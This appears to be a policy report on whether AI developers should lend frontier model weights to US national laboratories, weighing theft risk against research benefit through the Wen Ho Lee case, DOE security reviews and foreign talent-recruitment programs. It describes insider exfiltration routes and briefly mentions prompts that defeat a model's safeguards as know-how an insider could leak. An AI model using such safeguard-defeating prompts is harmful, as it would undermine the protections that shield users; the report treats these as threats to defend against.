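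Some versions of a model that a laboratory creates would be more dangerous than anything the developer sells. Scientists may retrain the model on biological data or reward it for better attack plans to find the limits of its abilities. A thief who took the retrained model would also get the benefit of the scientists' work. If the scientists had used classified data, the theft could also expose nuclear secrets. The laboratory should store these versions under stricter security than the original and delete them as soon as it has recorded the results.

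### What the study has to find

Theft risk alone can't decide whether to send the weights, because the study might prevent some other harm. Let *a* be the theft risk the copy adds and *L* the harm a theft would do. Let *b* be the chance that the study finds a serious flaw which safer access would have missed and which somebody then fixes, and let *B* be the harm this avoids. The copy is worth having if

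*bB* > *aL*.

If the two harms are equally large, then under the earlier assumptions a 30-day study would need about a 1 in 440 chance of finding such a flaw, and a year-long study about 1 in 37. If a theft would do ten times as much harm as the flaw, those chances would have to be about 2% and 27%. A short study of a model with a suspected problem could plausibly meet these thresholds, but keeping a copy for a year in case something turns up probably could not.

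*b* is easy to overestimate. It excludes flaws that scientists could also find without the weights, and the *AuditBench* results suggest there are many of these. It also excludes flaws that nobody acts on, and S. 2938 would not require a developer to act. Even if the developer did nothing, a discovery could still be useful if it gave officials or power companies time to prepare.

Tighter security reduces both the risk of theft and the amount of research a laboratory can do. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum post about protecting models from states, argues that many people in AI underestimate how much such security would slow research. If every experiment needed two approvals and a supervised visit, scientists might complete only a few in 30 days, and keeping the weights longer to compensate would add back some of the risk. The laboratory would do better to prepare the experiments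 on an openly published model and bring in the closed one once they worked.

The case for additional copies is much weaker than the case for the first. Five laboratories with the same model would find many of the same flaws, while the added theft risk in the example would rise from 2.7 to 12.7 points. Scientists from the other four could travel to the first laboratory or send their experiments to it over a classified network.

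## Espionage and lost data at the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories' past losses can help a developer estimate the chance that a laboratory would lose its copy of the weights. The best-documented case is that of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who copied nuclear weapons codes from a classified network onto portable tapes between 1993 and 1997. An insider stealing model weights would do much the same thing. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and the judge apologized to him for the months he had spent in jail, but the laboratory did not discover the copying until 1999.

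### How the inquiry settled on one scientist

The investigation that eventually exposed the copying began with a different loss. In 1995 a Chinese national gave the US government a cache of documents. One, dated 1988, contained details of several American nuclear warheads, including the W88, which the Navy's Trident II missiles carry. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), officials widely agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information but disagreed about whether this explained its rapid progress in weapon design in the early 1990s.

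The Department of Energy's investigators thought somebody had probably handed over a large amount of W88 data from one place, most likely Los Alamos. In May 1996 they gave the FBI a report naming Lee and his wife, Sylvia, a former Los Alamos employee, as the most logical suspects. Lee worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, and had visited China's weapon design institute on laboratory business in 1986 and 1988. The investigators allowed for other suspects and urged the FBI to take over the investigation. The FBI did, but it concentrated on the Lees and the W88.

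The FBI already had its own reasons to suspect Lee. In 1982 a wiretap recorded him calling a former Livermore scientist whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets to China, and he later falsely denied trying to contact the man. In 1994 the FBI learned that he knew a senior Chinese nuclear scientist whom he had never reported meeting, and that he had allegedly helped Chinese scientists with computer codes. That allegation was unrelated to the W88, but it should have led investigators to his computer, where they would have found the copying.

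The W88 inquiry was much too narrow. *Assessments*, part of a 1999 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, pointed out that the Chinese document described seven warheads. Investigators had pursued only one, and had looked only at bomb designers at the laboratories over a four-year period. W88 data had been available to many government and military organizations since at least 1983. The FBI's Albuquerque office eventually estimated that about 250 people a year had access to it. By September 1999 the government had separated the W88 question from Lee's copying, and a year later the search had reportedly shifted to the Pentagon and its contractors.

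A developer that shared its weights with several custodians could have the same difficulty. If a stolen copy turned up abroad, the developer, its cloud provider and the laboratory would each have reason to suspect one of the others of losing it. The developer could make a stolen copy traceable by making different tiny, harmless changes to each custodian's weights, although a thief might make those changes harder to detect by retraining the model.

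Reviewers and witnesses disagreed about whether Lee's ethnicity had made him a suspect. Lee, a native of Taiwan, became a US citizen in 1974. *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) reported that a Justice Department review had rejected the claim of racial bias. The Senate committee also rejected it. Fox News' *Supporters of Wen Ho Lee Blast Federal Report* quoted a supporter who thought a federal prosecutor could not be objective about the claim, and noted that the review's finding contradicted earlier Senate testimony. The plea agreement ended the case before the court could decide whether the government had singled Lee out. Two senators' summary of the FBI's case for surveillance cited China's practice of recruiting ethnic Chinese abroad, so Lee's ethnicity was part of the argument for watching him, even if his own conduct had first drawn attention.

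### How the files left the classified network

In 1993 and 1994, Lee used the classified system to assemble 19 collections of files on the design and testing of nuclear weapons. He moved them to the unclassified part of the laboratory's file storage, which was accessible from the internet, and copied 17 of the collections from there onto nine portable tapes. In 1997, while the FBI was investigating him, he made another tape, known as Tape N, by downloading files directly to it.

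Under his plea agreement, Lee (2000) admitted in *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* that he had used an unsecure computer in another division to put a national defense document on one of these tapes, Tape L. He also admitted he knew that he was not allowed to have the tape outside X Division.

An air gap between the classified and unclassified storage would have blocked the first route, but a user could still have written files straight to a tape and carried it out. To stop that, the laboratory would have needed workstations without drives or usable ports, or a rule that only a second person could write to portable media. A classified network holding model weights would need the same protection, which would be hardest to apply to the administrators who maintain its machines, since they sometimes have to carry software in and failed parts out.

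Lee's nine tapes from 1993 and 1994 held a little over 806 megabytes of data. A one-terabyte model is more than 1,200 times as large and would have filled about 6,700 of his tapes, which could hold 150 megabytes each. Today a model that size fits on one small drive, so its size alone no longer protects it.

Experts disagreed about how much damage the files could do. Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance." Another expert told the FBI that a foreign power could not build or copy American weapons from the files alone, though they would save it years of research. Prosecutors described the data as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data, but the Congressional Research Service's *China* (updated in 2006) describes it as not classified at the time. Younger assumed that whoever had the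 codes knew how to use them. Someone who steals a model and the software that runs it needs less expertise, because the model answers questions in plain language.

### Warnings that nobody followed up

Los Alamos had software that could have caught Lee in the first year. The Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Recording system, or NADIR, tracked each scientist's normal pattern of computer use and flagged departures from it. In 1993 it flagged Lee's downloads, but an official who knew about the alert did not investigate it or report it to the department's counterintelligence staff or the FBI.

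The official had an excuse. DOE told the Senate committee that NADIR flagged an average of 180 users a week, or more than 9,000 alerts a year. The system was new, and many other scientists were moving files because the laboratory was changing its computers. The committee suggested automatically comparing the alerts with a list of people under investigation. That would have taken little effort and might have exposed Lee in 1994, but it would not catch an insider whom nobody yet suspected. A laboratory holding model weights could do better by keeping them on a machine with so few users that somebody could check every alert the same day.

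The FBI could have searched Lee's files years before it did. In November 1996 it asked a DOE counterintelligence official at Los Alamos about getting access to Lee's computer. Lee had signed a form in 1995 consenting to monitoring, but the official did not find it, and FBI lawyers decided that they needed a surveillance order. In August 1997 the Justice Department refused to send the FBI's application to the court. The Attorney General's Review Team, which reviewed the case for the department, concluded in its *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments* that the FBI could have searched the files without an order at any time from 1996 to 1998, and perhaps as early as 1994.

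The FBI at first wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets, because removing it might have alerted him. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told DOE that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave him in place, but DOE did nothing for 16 months. During that time Lee could use X Division's classified computers and a vault of 50,000 classified documents. The review team found that officials had kept asking what Lee was working on when they should have asked which secrets he could get to.

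Leaving a suspect in place can help prosecutors build a case, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) warned that the government had no regular process for weighing this against the risk of further losses. With model weights, it is better to remove the suspect early, because one more day of access might be enough to copy the whole model, and a later arrest would not undo that. A laboratory can also suspend someone's access to one machine without accusing them of anything, especially if it routinely rotates people on and off the study.

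DOE finally gave Lee a polygraph test and suspended his access to X Division on December 23, 1998, when he returned from a trip to Taiwan. Nobody searched his office, where Lee later said the tapes still were. That night he tried the division's doors at 9:36 and 9:39, and he came back at 3:31 in the morning. He tried to get in almost 20 times before February 10, and sometimes succeeded by walking in behind other employees. He got his computer account restored by phoning the help desk, and deleted files on six days in January and February. He called the help desk again when he couldn't make the deleted files disappear from the directory.

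The laboratory's systems had recorded the attempted entries, but the FBI did not learn of them until March 2000 because people did not share the information. If a help desk restores suspended accounts without asking why they were suspended, one phone call can defeat an expensive security system.

### Fifty-nine counts and one guilty plea

In early March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had advanced its weapons program with stolen American secrets. Two days later, Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, as Mink (2000) told the House in *Investigation and Treatment of Wen Ho Lee*. Investigators did not find the evidence that he had copied files until afterward, when they discovered a list of the files in a notebook in his office.

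A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts on December 10, 1999. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. The other 20 were ten counts of unlawfully obtaining defense information and ten of keeping it (Congressional Record, 2000). The government persuaded the court to hold Lee without bail, mostly in solitary confinement, by arguing that he might reveal where the missing tapes were or that a foreign service might take him out of the country.

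The case ended nine months later. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that on September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to Count 57, which concerned keeping Tape L, and the government dropped the other 58 counts. He was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served, and he promised to answer questions under oath about what had happened to the tapes.

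Judge James Parker told Lee that he had been "terribly wronged" by the conditions of his detention, and apologized for having been led to order it. But he also thought that Lee had faced some risk of conviction at trial and that 278 days in detention was not an unjust punishment for the offense. He noted that nobody had really disputed the copying, only the reason for it.

The reason is still unknown. Lee swore that he had never passed the tapes to anyone or intended to, and said he had destroyed the missing ones. Investigators did not find them. According to The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, Attorney General Janet Reno and Freeh told senators later that month that a jury would have convicted him on every count. But those counts were for mishandling information, so convictions on all of them would not have shown that he gave it to China.

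The Senate committee was as critical of the prosecution as of the search. It thought the government could have reached much the same agreement in December 1999, when Lee's lawyer offered to have him take a polygraph test about the tapes. It also questioned why officials who called Lee so dangerous in court had never tried to tap his phone after they learned of the tapes. Harsh treatment itself harms security, because a scientist who has put a file on the wrong drive is less likely to report it if he expects to be treated as a spy. The laboratory may then have a stray copy of the weights it doesn't know about.

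### The Cox, Rudman and Bellows reviews

Three official reviews between 1999 and 2000 shaped what Congress and the public believed about the laboratories. The reviews had different subjects, and none established that Lee gave China the W88 design, though a reader who conflates them can easily conclude that he did.

A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican, investigated how China acquired American military technology. In May 1999 it reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. The House Select Committee (1999) judged that thefts from the national weapons laboratories had saved China years of effort, and that China could start producing weapons based on the stolen designs within a decade.

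Other officials accepted that espionage had occurred but were less sure of its effects. The intelligence agencies' damage assessment, completed a month earlier, concluded that the stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's program to develop future weapons. President Clinton said that China had at most slightly increased its deployed nuclear threat in 15 years and had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, compared with more than 6,000 American ones. PFIAB endorsed the damage assessment and rejected the views that China had learned very little and that it had nearly duplicated the W88. PFIAB also pointed out that many other organizations had the W88 data, which is a good reason not to blame the laboratories for all of the leak.

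PFIAB's own review is usually called the Rudman report, after the board's chairman, former Senator Warren Rudman. Its title, *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*, is a phrase PFIAB used in the foreword to describe the Department of Energy's previous two decades. The panel examined how the department managed security and did not try to determine whether anyone had spied. It found that officials had known about most of the problems for years and repeatedly failed to fix them. Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999) quoted the panel as saying that computer networks at five weapons sites were still "riddled with vulnerabilities."

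The panel doubted that the department could correct itself, and its account of one attempted reform shows why. In 1997 a government counterintelligence board found that DOE had carried out few of the recommendations from a decade of studies, and it made 25 more. Clinton signed a directive based on that work in February 1998. Officials then argued about which laboratories the directive covered and how widely to use polygraphs, and the laboratories did not receive an implementation plan until March 1999.

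According to the Arms Control Association, the report's main recommendation was to give all nuclear weapons research and stockpile management to a new semi-autonomous organization. PFIAB praised the reforms Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had begun, including new security and oversight offices, but Richardson and Rudman disagreed in public about reorganization. The Los Angeles Times (1999) quoted Rudman as saying that Richardson was "being seduced by his own bureaucracy" and that somebody could still put classified data on a disk "and walk out the door."

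Congress largely sided with Rudman and in September 1999 passed a defense law creating NNSA, a separate agency inside the department that began work on March 1, 2000. This gave the weapons laboratories a clearer chain of command, so a developer negotiating over weights would know which officials were responsible for securing them. But creating the agency did not by itself close the routes Lee used, and many of the same people kept working on the same machines.

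Federal prosecutor Randy Bellows led the third review, the Justice Department's examination of the Lee investigation. His team's report of nearly 800 pages, finished in May 2000, found that the FBI's work on Lee in the mid-1990s had been badly flawed in almost every respect. For much of that time, the case was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence program. The FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2001) highlighted the team's finding that the FBI had spent "years investigating the wrong crime."

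Bellows's team blamed DOE for sending the FBI in the wrong direction. A scientific panel had found a limited loss of classified data, and DOE officials had misrepresented its conclusions when they passed the case on. The Senate committee thought this was too lenient on the FBI, because DOE's report contained many caveats and the FBI had a duty to test it. The FBI also objected, replying in *Statement of Assistant Director John E. Collingwood* that the review covered only part of one investigation and that the bureau's persistence had produced the indictment.

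The committee and Bellows's team both thought that the Justice Department should have approved the 1997 surveillance application. But Bellows's team added that the application repeated DOE's misrepresentations and that nobody who knew the truth could have submitted it. The best way to catch Lee was to look at computer records that the laboratory already owned, which did not depend on the application.

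### Losses by other routes

Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and was not related to Wen Ho Lee, gave away secrets by talking rather than through files. According to the Congressional Research Service, he admitted in December 1997 that he had told weapons scientists about classified work on using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions during a 1985 trip to China. He had also lectured there in 1997 on radar that could track submarines, and failed to disclose the lectures. His lawyer said he had wanted to help Chinese colleagues and improve his reputation. He received a year in a halfway house. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because DOE had since declassified the laser work and the Navy did not want to discuss the radar in court.

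Peter Lee disclosed secrets by talking, so no network control would have stopped him. A scientist could not give away a model this way, because nobody can memorize a trillion weights, but could still reveal the developer's training methods or the prompts that defeat the model's safeguards.

The Congressional Research Service also describes an earlier case at Livermore. Press reports in 1990 accused China of stealing neutron bomb data there in the late 1970s or early 1980s. Livermore dismissed a scientist after a two-year investigation, but prosecutors did not have enough evidence to charge him. He was the person Wen Ho Lee phoned in the 1982 call that the FBI recorded. There is no public account of how the data got out, so it is hard to tell which defenses would have helped.

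William Cleveland Jr., who led the FBI's investigation of that case, retired from the bureau in 1993 and became a counterintelligence official at Livermore. In April 2003 authorities arrested Katrina Leung, a paid FBI informant on China, and the agent who handled her. Leung had allegedly told China in 1990 about the neutron bomb investigation. Press reports identified Cleveland as a second agent who had had a relationship with her. Livermore suspended his clearance and took his equipment, and he resigned. The laboratory said the FBI had given it no information that classified material was compromised. A judge later dismissed the document charges against Leung, who pleaded guilty to making false statements and to a tax offense.

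Cleveland's case shows that security staff are insiders too. A counterintelligence officer who oversaw a study of model weights might never touch the model, but would know which scientists were in debt, which alerts the laboratory ignored and whom it already suspected. A laboratory should count its security staff among the people who could help a thief, and have someone outside the laboratory check on them.

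Some losses were failures of record-keeping. In 2000 Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data were missing from a secure vault. They were later found behind a photocopier, but the laboratory could not rule out that someone had copied them in the meantime, since copying could have left no trace. In 2004 the laboratory stopped much of its work over missing classified disks that had never existed and were listed in its inventory by mistake.

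The false alarm shows that bad records can be expensive even when nothing is missing. For model weights, even an accurate inventory of drives is not enough, because someone can copy a file and leave the drive in place. A laboratory would need a second record of every version of the model that scientists create and every machine that has held one, and could regularly compare that record with what is on the disks.

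### What changed after 1999

Richardson's 1999 program addressed most of the weaknesses that Lee had exploited. DOE would continually monitor its computers for improper use and put new controls on removable drives and other devices that could download files. Every computer would display a warning that the government could search it, which should prevent another dispute over whether investigators needed an order. DOE would also ask Congress for $50 million over two years for computer security, give polygraph tests to employees with access to sensitive information, and have its headquarters choose the candidates for counterintelligence posts at the weapons laboratories.

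The Counterintelligence Reform Act, which became law in December 2000, addressed the confusion between agencies. It requires the FBI to notify the affected agency in writing when it opens a full espionage investigation, and to tell the agency's head how the agency's actions might affect the case. The Senate committee said this would prevent a repeat of 1998, when DOE's new counterintelligence chief apparently spent months in the job before anyone told him that Freeh no longer needed Lee kept in place. The notices go only to agencies, so a developer whose weights were at risk would have to negotiate for any warning of its own.

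Early evidence on the reforms is mixed. *Nuclear Security* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the laboratories had implemented the department's access controls, including the rule that people may see only what their work requires. But it also found that the requirements could still permit unnecessary access. A laboratory could therefore follow the rules and still let someone like Lee reach far more than he needed. A weight study would be safer if the laboratory named each person who may use the model and removed each name when that person's part of the work ended.

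Polygraphs are the least convincing of the reforms, partly because specialists read Lee's charts so differently that a pass should not count for much. The contractor that examined him in December 1998 reported no sign of deception, and the FBI's Albuquerque office nearly closed the case. DOE's own quality check could not support that result, and FBI examiners thought he had failed or that the test was inconclusive. Two outside experts who later reviewed the charts for the Senate committee could not say that Lee had been truthful, and both found fault with the questions.

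Polygraph tests would make serious errors even if examiners agreed. Suppose a laboratory tests 300 people, one of whom is a thief, and the test catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. The test would flag about 30 honest employees and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the thief. Polygraphs still have some use, because fear of being tested may deter some people and others may confess during the interview. But a laboratory could not safely give someone access to the weights just because they passed, and it would lose good scientists if it dismissed everyone the test flagged.

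The case for controls on ports and drives is stronger, because they don't depend on judging anyone's character. If a workstation cannot write to portable media, a scientist has to find another way to take files out, whether she is a spy, careless or in a hurry. Rudman complained in 1999 that this basic protection was missing. A developer should ask for a demonstration on the machines that would hold its model, since a department-wide policy may exempt the people who maintain those machines.

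### Why the cases do not give a rate of loss

Nobody knows what share of thefts are discovered, so dividing the known cases by the number of cleared employees would not give the chance that any one person steals the weights. Three known cases suggest about three real ones if investigators catch 90% of insiders who steal, but about 30 if they catch 10%. Luck also played a large part in the discoveries. Investigators found Lee's copying during an inquiry into something else, and an FBI agent testified that they had come within days of losing the evidence Lee had deleted.

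Discovery is also slow. Almost six years passed between Lee's first downloads and the search of his office, and China had the W88 data for years before American officials knew. If other thefts take as long to surface, the most recent years will look safer than they were. The same would apply to OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos. Even if the yearly risk of theft were 30%, that copy would have a 70% chance of getting through a year without being stolen.

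The cases are hard to count consistently. Wen Ho Lee moved secrets to tapes that investigators never found, but nobody proved that anyone else received them. The W88 data reached China, but investigators never established who provided it or even whether it came from a laboratory. Peter Lee gave away information that the government later declassified. None of these cases would appear in a count of espionage convictions, but counting every broken rule would include thousands of harmless mistakes.

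The known cases also depend on where investigators look. The suspects in the three publicly reported cases involving China at the laboratories were all scientists with roots in Taiwan. That could reflect whom China tried to recruit, whom the FBI chose to investigate, or both. A laboratory that took the pattern at face value would watch one group of employees closely and might miss a thief from any other. Schemes that openly pay scientists for their expertise raise a similar difficulty, because much of what those scientists share is legal.

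Finally, conditions have changed too much for an old rate to apply today. The system Lee used let him move files from classified to unclassified storage, which a modern air-gapped machine should prevent. But a portable drive now holds thousands of times as much data as his tapes did, and a frontier model may also attract criminals and companies that would have had no use for a warhead code.

A laboratory could learn more from a test than from its history. It could put a model-sized file of random numbers on the machine that will hold the weights and ask a trusted employee with ordinary access to try to get it out of the building without being stopped. A second tester could try with administrator access, and a third could phone the help desk to have a suspended account restored. The laboratory and the developer could then measure how far each tester got and how long it took before anyone questioned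 them. A laboratory that failed would know what to fix before accepting the weights, though passing would not prove the weights safe from a foreign intelligence service.

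## Foreign talent-recruitment programs and the laboratories

A foreign government can benefit from a laboratory's work without stealing anything, by hiring its scientists. A talent-recruitment program pays or honors researchers abroad for bringing expertise or technology to the state that runs it. The best known is China's Thousand Talents Program, which has a separate branch for younger scientists. Most of the research involved is unclassified, and much of the sharing is legal. A laboratory that held a company's model weights would need to know whether such a program could influence the few people with access to them.

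### How the programs work

The programs recruit with money, better career prospects and appeals to patriotism, according to *Containment Breach*, a 2025 report on DOE's research security by the House Select Committee on China. Some recruits move to China, while others keep their jobs and take a second post there. The committee describes a scientist at the Carnegie Institution of Washington who began a nine-year appointment at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in 2011 and led a research team there. The Thousand Talents Program selected him in 2012. He kept his American post throughout and worked on research funded by DOE and the Pentagon, although the committee could not confirm that any DOE award was in his name.

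Recruits can pass on considerable know-how without copying a file. The committee obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about an American professor's 12-year partnership with Wuhan University of Technology. It credits him with helping to set up a joint laboratory, publish papers and train young scientists, and with leading China to new materials for advanced weapons. The document may exaggerate his importance, but teaching and joint experiments, which are ordinary scientific work, are a plausible way to transfer know-how.

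Talent-program contracts can go further than an ordinary job offer. When Congress defined "malign" talent programs in 2022, it listed terms such as paying a researcher to transfer intellectual property without permission, requiring the researcher to recruit others, and forbidding the researcher to tell an American employer about the arrangement.

For years, American scientists could usually join a talent program without breaking any law, and got into trouble mainly for hiding the arrangement from an employer or an agency that funded their research. Universities have similar disclosure duties. In 2024 the University of Maryland paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had not disclosed foreign support in federal grant proposals. Since 2019, DOE has barred its employees and its laboratory contractors' staff from the talent programs of countries it considers a risk. The 2022 law directed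 federal agencies to bar participants in malign programs from research they fund. A laboratory scientist could therefore lose their job today for signing a contract that might have broken no rule if they had signed it openly in 2012.

### The "Los Alamos Club"

In March 2017 the South China Morning Post reported that many former Los Alamos scientists were doing military research in China, where people called them the "Los Alamos Club." One was Chen Shiyi, who directed a laboratory at Peking University and was central to developing a Chinese hypersonic glide vehicle. Greg Levesque of the intelligence company Strider Technologies told Federal News Network that the article had frustrated him because it did not explain who was in the club or what they were doing, so he had his staff search public sources for the answers.

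Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) counted at least 162 scientists who worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021, including at least 59 Thousand Talents recruits. According to Strider figures cited in a letter from the Office of Rep. Waltz (2022), 113 of the returnees had been postdoctoral researchers or permanent staff, and Chinese talent programs had selected at least 90 of those 113. Fox News' *China recruited top scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory to aid military* (2022) reports that only 15 of the returnees had been permanent staff.

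Strider's count shows that a foreign government has gained from the laboratory's training, but not how often this happens. The 162 returnees amount to fewer than five a year, and the count does not include Chinese scientists who worked at Los Alamos and stayed in the United States. The high share with talent awards may mean that the programs persuaded people to return, or that they gave money to good scientists who were going home anyway, and probably both happened.

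Strider Technologies also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells this kind of intelligence and its *Los Alamos to the PRC* uses the findings to advertise advice on protecting an organization from recruitment. That doesn't make the count wrong, since other researchers can check the public sources. But those sources show where a scientist works better than they show what the scientist took along.

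Press accounts differ on how much secret work the returnees had seen. Asia Times reported that Strider acknowledged Chinese scientists lacked access to the most sensitive technology at Los Alamos, though it cited cases in which researchers passed export-controlled technology to China. Fox News wrote that many of the 15 permanent staff had held very high clearances. If so, this group is more relevant to model weights than the other 147, but it averages fewer than one person every two years over 35 years. One returnee mentioned in the 2017 article said he had held neither a clearance nor US citizenship.

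A 2019 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, described a case closer to the theft of weights, in which a Thousand Talents participant removed about 30,000 electronic files from a national laboratory before leaving for China. Controls on copying would be the right defense against that, but they would do nothing about a scientist who leaves with only her experience.

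| What a scientist does | Usual legal position | What it could mean for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a job in China after leaving the laboratory | Legal, unless she shares protected information | She takes know-how but no files |
| Holds a second post abroad and reports it | Legal for many academics; DOE bars laboratory staff from the talent programs of countries it considers a risk | Another employer has a claim on her work |
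| Hides a second post | Can be fraud or a false statement | Good reason to suspend her access, even if nothing is missing |
| Takes restricted files or technology | A crime | The weights themselves could be lost |

### What the House committee found at DOE

The Select Committee, which released its report jointly with the House Intelligence Committee, mostly examined published research. It found about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged DOE funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. About 2,200 of them involved an institution in what the committee calls China's defense research and industrial base.

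That category includes military units, weapons manufacturers and China's main nuclear weapons complex, but also 58 universities that a Chinese defense agency helps to run. Some, such as Zhejiang University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, are large institutions with many civilian departments. A chemistry paper with a co-author at Zhejiang counts the same as one with a co-author in the weapons complex. Many papers also credit only a laboratory's general operating contract, so a reader can't tell whether DOE paid for the research or a visitor used one of its instruments. The committee rightly complains that this makes oversight harder, but it also makes the count of 2,200 papers a poor measure of harm.

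Anyone can read these papers, so counting them can't show that a secret leaked. The committee responds that collaborators learn much more than they publish. They see raw data and failed experiments, and can question leading experts about problems in their own work. That is a good argument, and it would also apply to a study of model weights. A visitor who never had access to the weights could still learn from conversations which methods had defeated the model's safeguards.

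The committee's criticism of DOE's oversight is more useful to a developer than its count of papers. DOE did not set up its research security office until 2023, and the office still could not see all of the department's grants and awards. DOE did not check on research after approving it, even when the approval required researchers to take precautions. The office had two contract analysts for Chinese-language sources. Each would have had to review more than four papers every working day for two years to keep up with all 4,350.

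The most troubling episode involved an outside review of the laboratories' security. A federally funded research center interviewed scientists, surveyed sites and gave DOE an unclassified report on significant failures, including some that involved DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. The committee says that the office's director then classified the report to suppress it. The director had left the job by the time the committee published its findings. There may have been a legitimate reason to classify the report, since a list of unfixed weaknesses at nuclear sites could be sensitive even if every item on it was unclassified. Either way, a developer without cleared staff could not have read the report before deciding whether to send its weights.

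DOE did not immediately answer questions about the committee's report, according to Klepper and Tang of the Associated Press. The committee says several DOE executives argued that Chinese researchers should see how advanced the laboratories are, so that they go home and tell their colleagues to give up. That argument is weak, since a visitor who sees a better method is more likely to copy it. But this account comes from the executives' opponents, and DOE has made better arguments elsewhere. The committee acknowledges that DOE appeared to be meeting the minimum the law required. The Chinese Embassy rejected the findings, telling Klepper and Tang that a few American politicians were using national security to obstruct normal research.

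### The rules in late 2026

The ban on talent programs applies to laboratory staff whatever their citizenship, while most of the newer rules apply to foreign nationals whether or not they have joined a program. Neither can replace the other, because a nationality check would not flag a US citizen on a Chinese contract, and a check for talent programs would not flag a Chinese student without one.

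Congress has focused on nationality. In February 2025, lawmakers at a Senate hearing discussed whether to extend the weapons laboratories' ban on nationals of adversary countries to all 17 laboratories, MeriTalk reported. The defense bill for fiscal 2026 added further restrictions on these nationals' access, according to The Washington Times (2025). DOE was also changing its procedures. In December, Young (2025) warned colleagues at an open-science laboratory in Virginia, in *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals*, that new vetting steps could affect site visits and international meetings.

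The Department of Energy's current order on foreign visitors, *DOE O 142.3C* (2026), exempts foreign delivery, service and vendor staff in areas open to the public. It also exempts them in other areas if someone escorts them the whole time and they meet the site's other security requirements. This is sensible for a person fixing an elevator, but would be less so for a technician replacing a drive in the machine that holds the weights, since an escort may not know which drive matters. The order covers unclassified access, so a classified machine room would have stricter rules, but an unclassified one might not.

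Further restrictions are still proposals. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, leads the GATE Act in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton backs a companion bill, according to the Washington Free Beacon (2026). The July draft, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines the people it covers by their access to a laboratory's premises or information. The bill could therefore apply to someone who only logs in from abroad, as an outside researcher might to use a model on a laboratory's open side.

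The Select Committee wants to go further and bar nationals of countries of concern from using laboratory equipment or computers in any way that could help a foreign government or company. Its chairman, Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, also wrote a bill to cut off federal research money for scientists who work with risky foreign institutions. The House passed the bill, but the annual defense law did not include it. In January 2026, Cotton and 11 other Republican senators asked DOE to keep Chinese nationals away from AI work under the Genesis Mission, according to MeriTalk.

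### Objections to the crackdown

DOE's main objection to broad bans has been the loss of scientists. When the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed an earlier ban in 2024, a DOE spokesperson told AIP that it would have "a significant impact on our national laboratories." The Biden White House objected to a similar House proposal for the weapons laboratories, arguing that it would limit talks with Chinese and Russian experts on stopping the spread of weapons and that existing screening already kept visitors away from protected information, AIP reported.

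Supporters of a ban think the laboratories can find enough talent elsewhere. Han reported that Paul Dabbar, DOE's under secretary for science in the first Trump administration, told the Senate in 2025 that the laboratories should exclude Chinese nationals by default, with DOE able to make exceptions. The Select Committee points to the many qualified researchers with no ties to a foreign military. It also complains that nobody has studied what American scientists gain from working with Chinese partners. That is true, but it also weakens the committee's own case, because without such a study nobody knows how much American scientists would lose under a ban.

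The China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft, raises a different objection. Prosecutors also used it to charge university scientists with hiding Chinese posts or funding, and some of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury deadlocked. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said it had contributed to a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently, though he had not found that bias drove the prosecutions.

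The initiative's defenders can reasonably say that hidden foreign income matters even when no secrets have leaked. A scientist who conceals a contract has an employer that the laboratory doesn't know about, and that employer can threaten to expose her. But the laboratory can deal with most such cases by requiring disclosure and removing access. An innocent scientist who is criminally charged can lose years of work before a court clears her, and other scientists of Chinese descent may decide that federal research isn't worth the risk.

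According to the Select Committee, a 2007 Chinese plan to attract overseas scientists treats ethnic Chinese born abroad as "returnees." Investigators who follow China's recruiting will therefore meet many people of Chinese descent and may start to treat ancestry as evidence, as some thought had happened to Wen Ho Lee. Ancestry is a bad screening test because nearly everyone it flags has done nothing wrong. Questions about contracts, income and travel are much better, and a laboratory can ask them of everyone. A fair process also improves security, because scientists who receive offers from abroad have to feel safe reporting them.

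### What this implies for people who handle weights

Nearly all of these findings concern unclassified science. Every paper in the House count is public, most of Strider's returnees were not permanent staff, and the committee's case studies are about academics with outside appointments. Applying a rate from any of these numbers to a few dozen cleared people working with weights on a classified network would be a mistake. With rare exceptions, those people would be US citizens, so rules based on nationality would hardly affect them. They would also have gone through a background investigation that covers foreign contacts.

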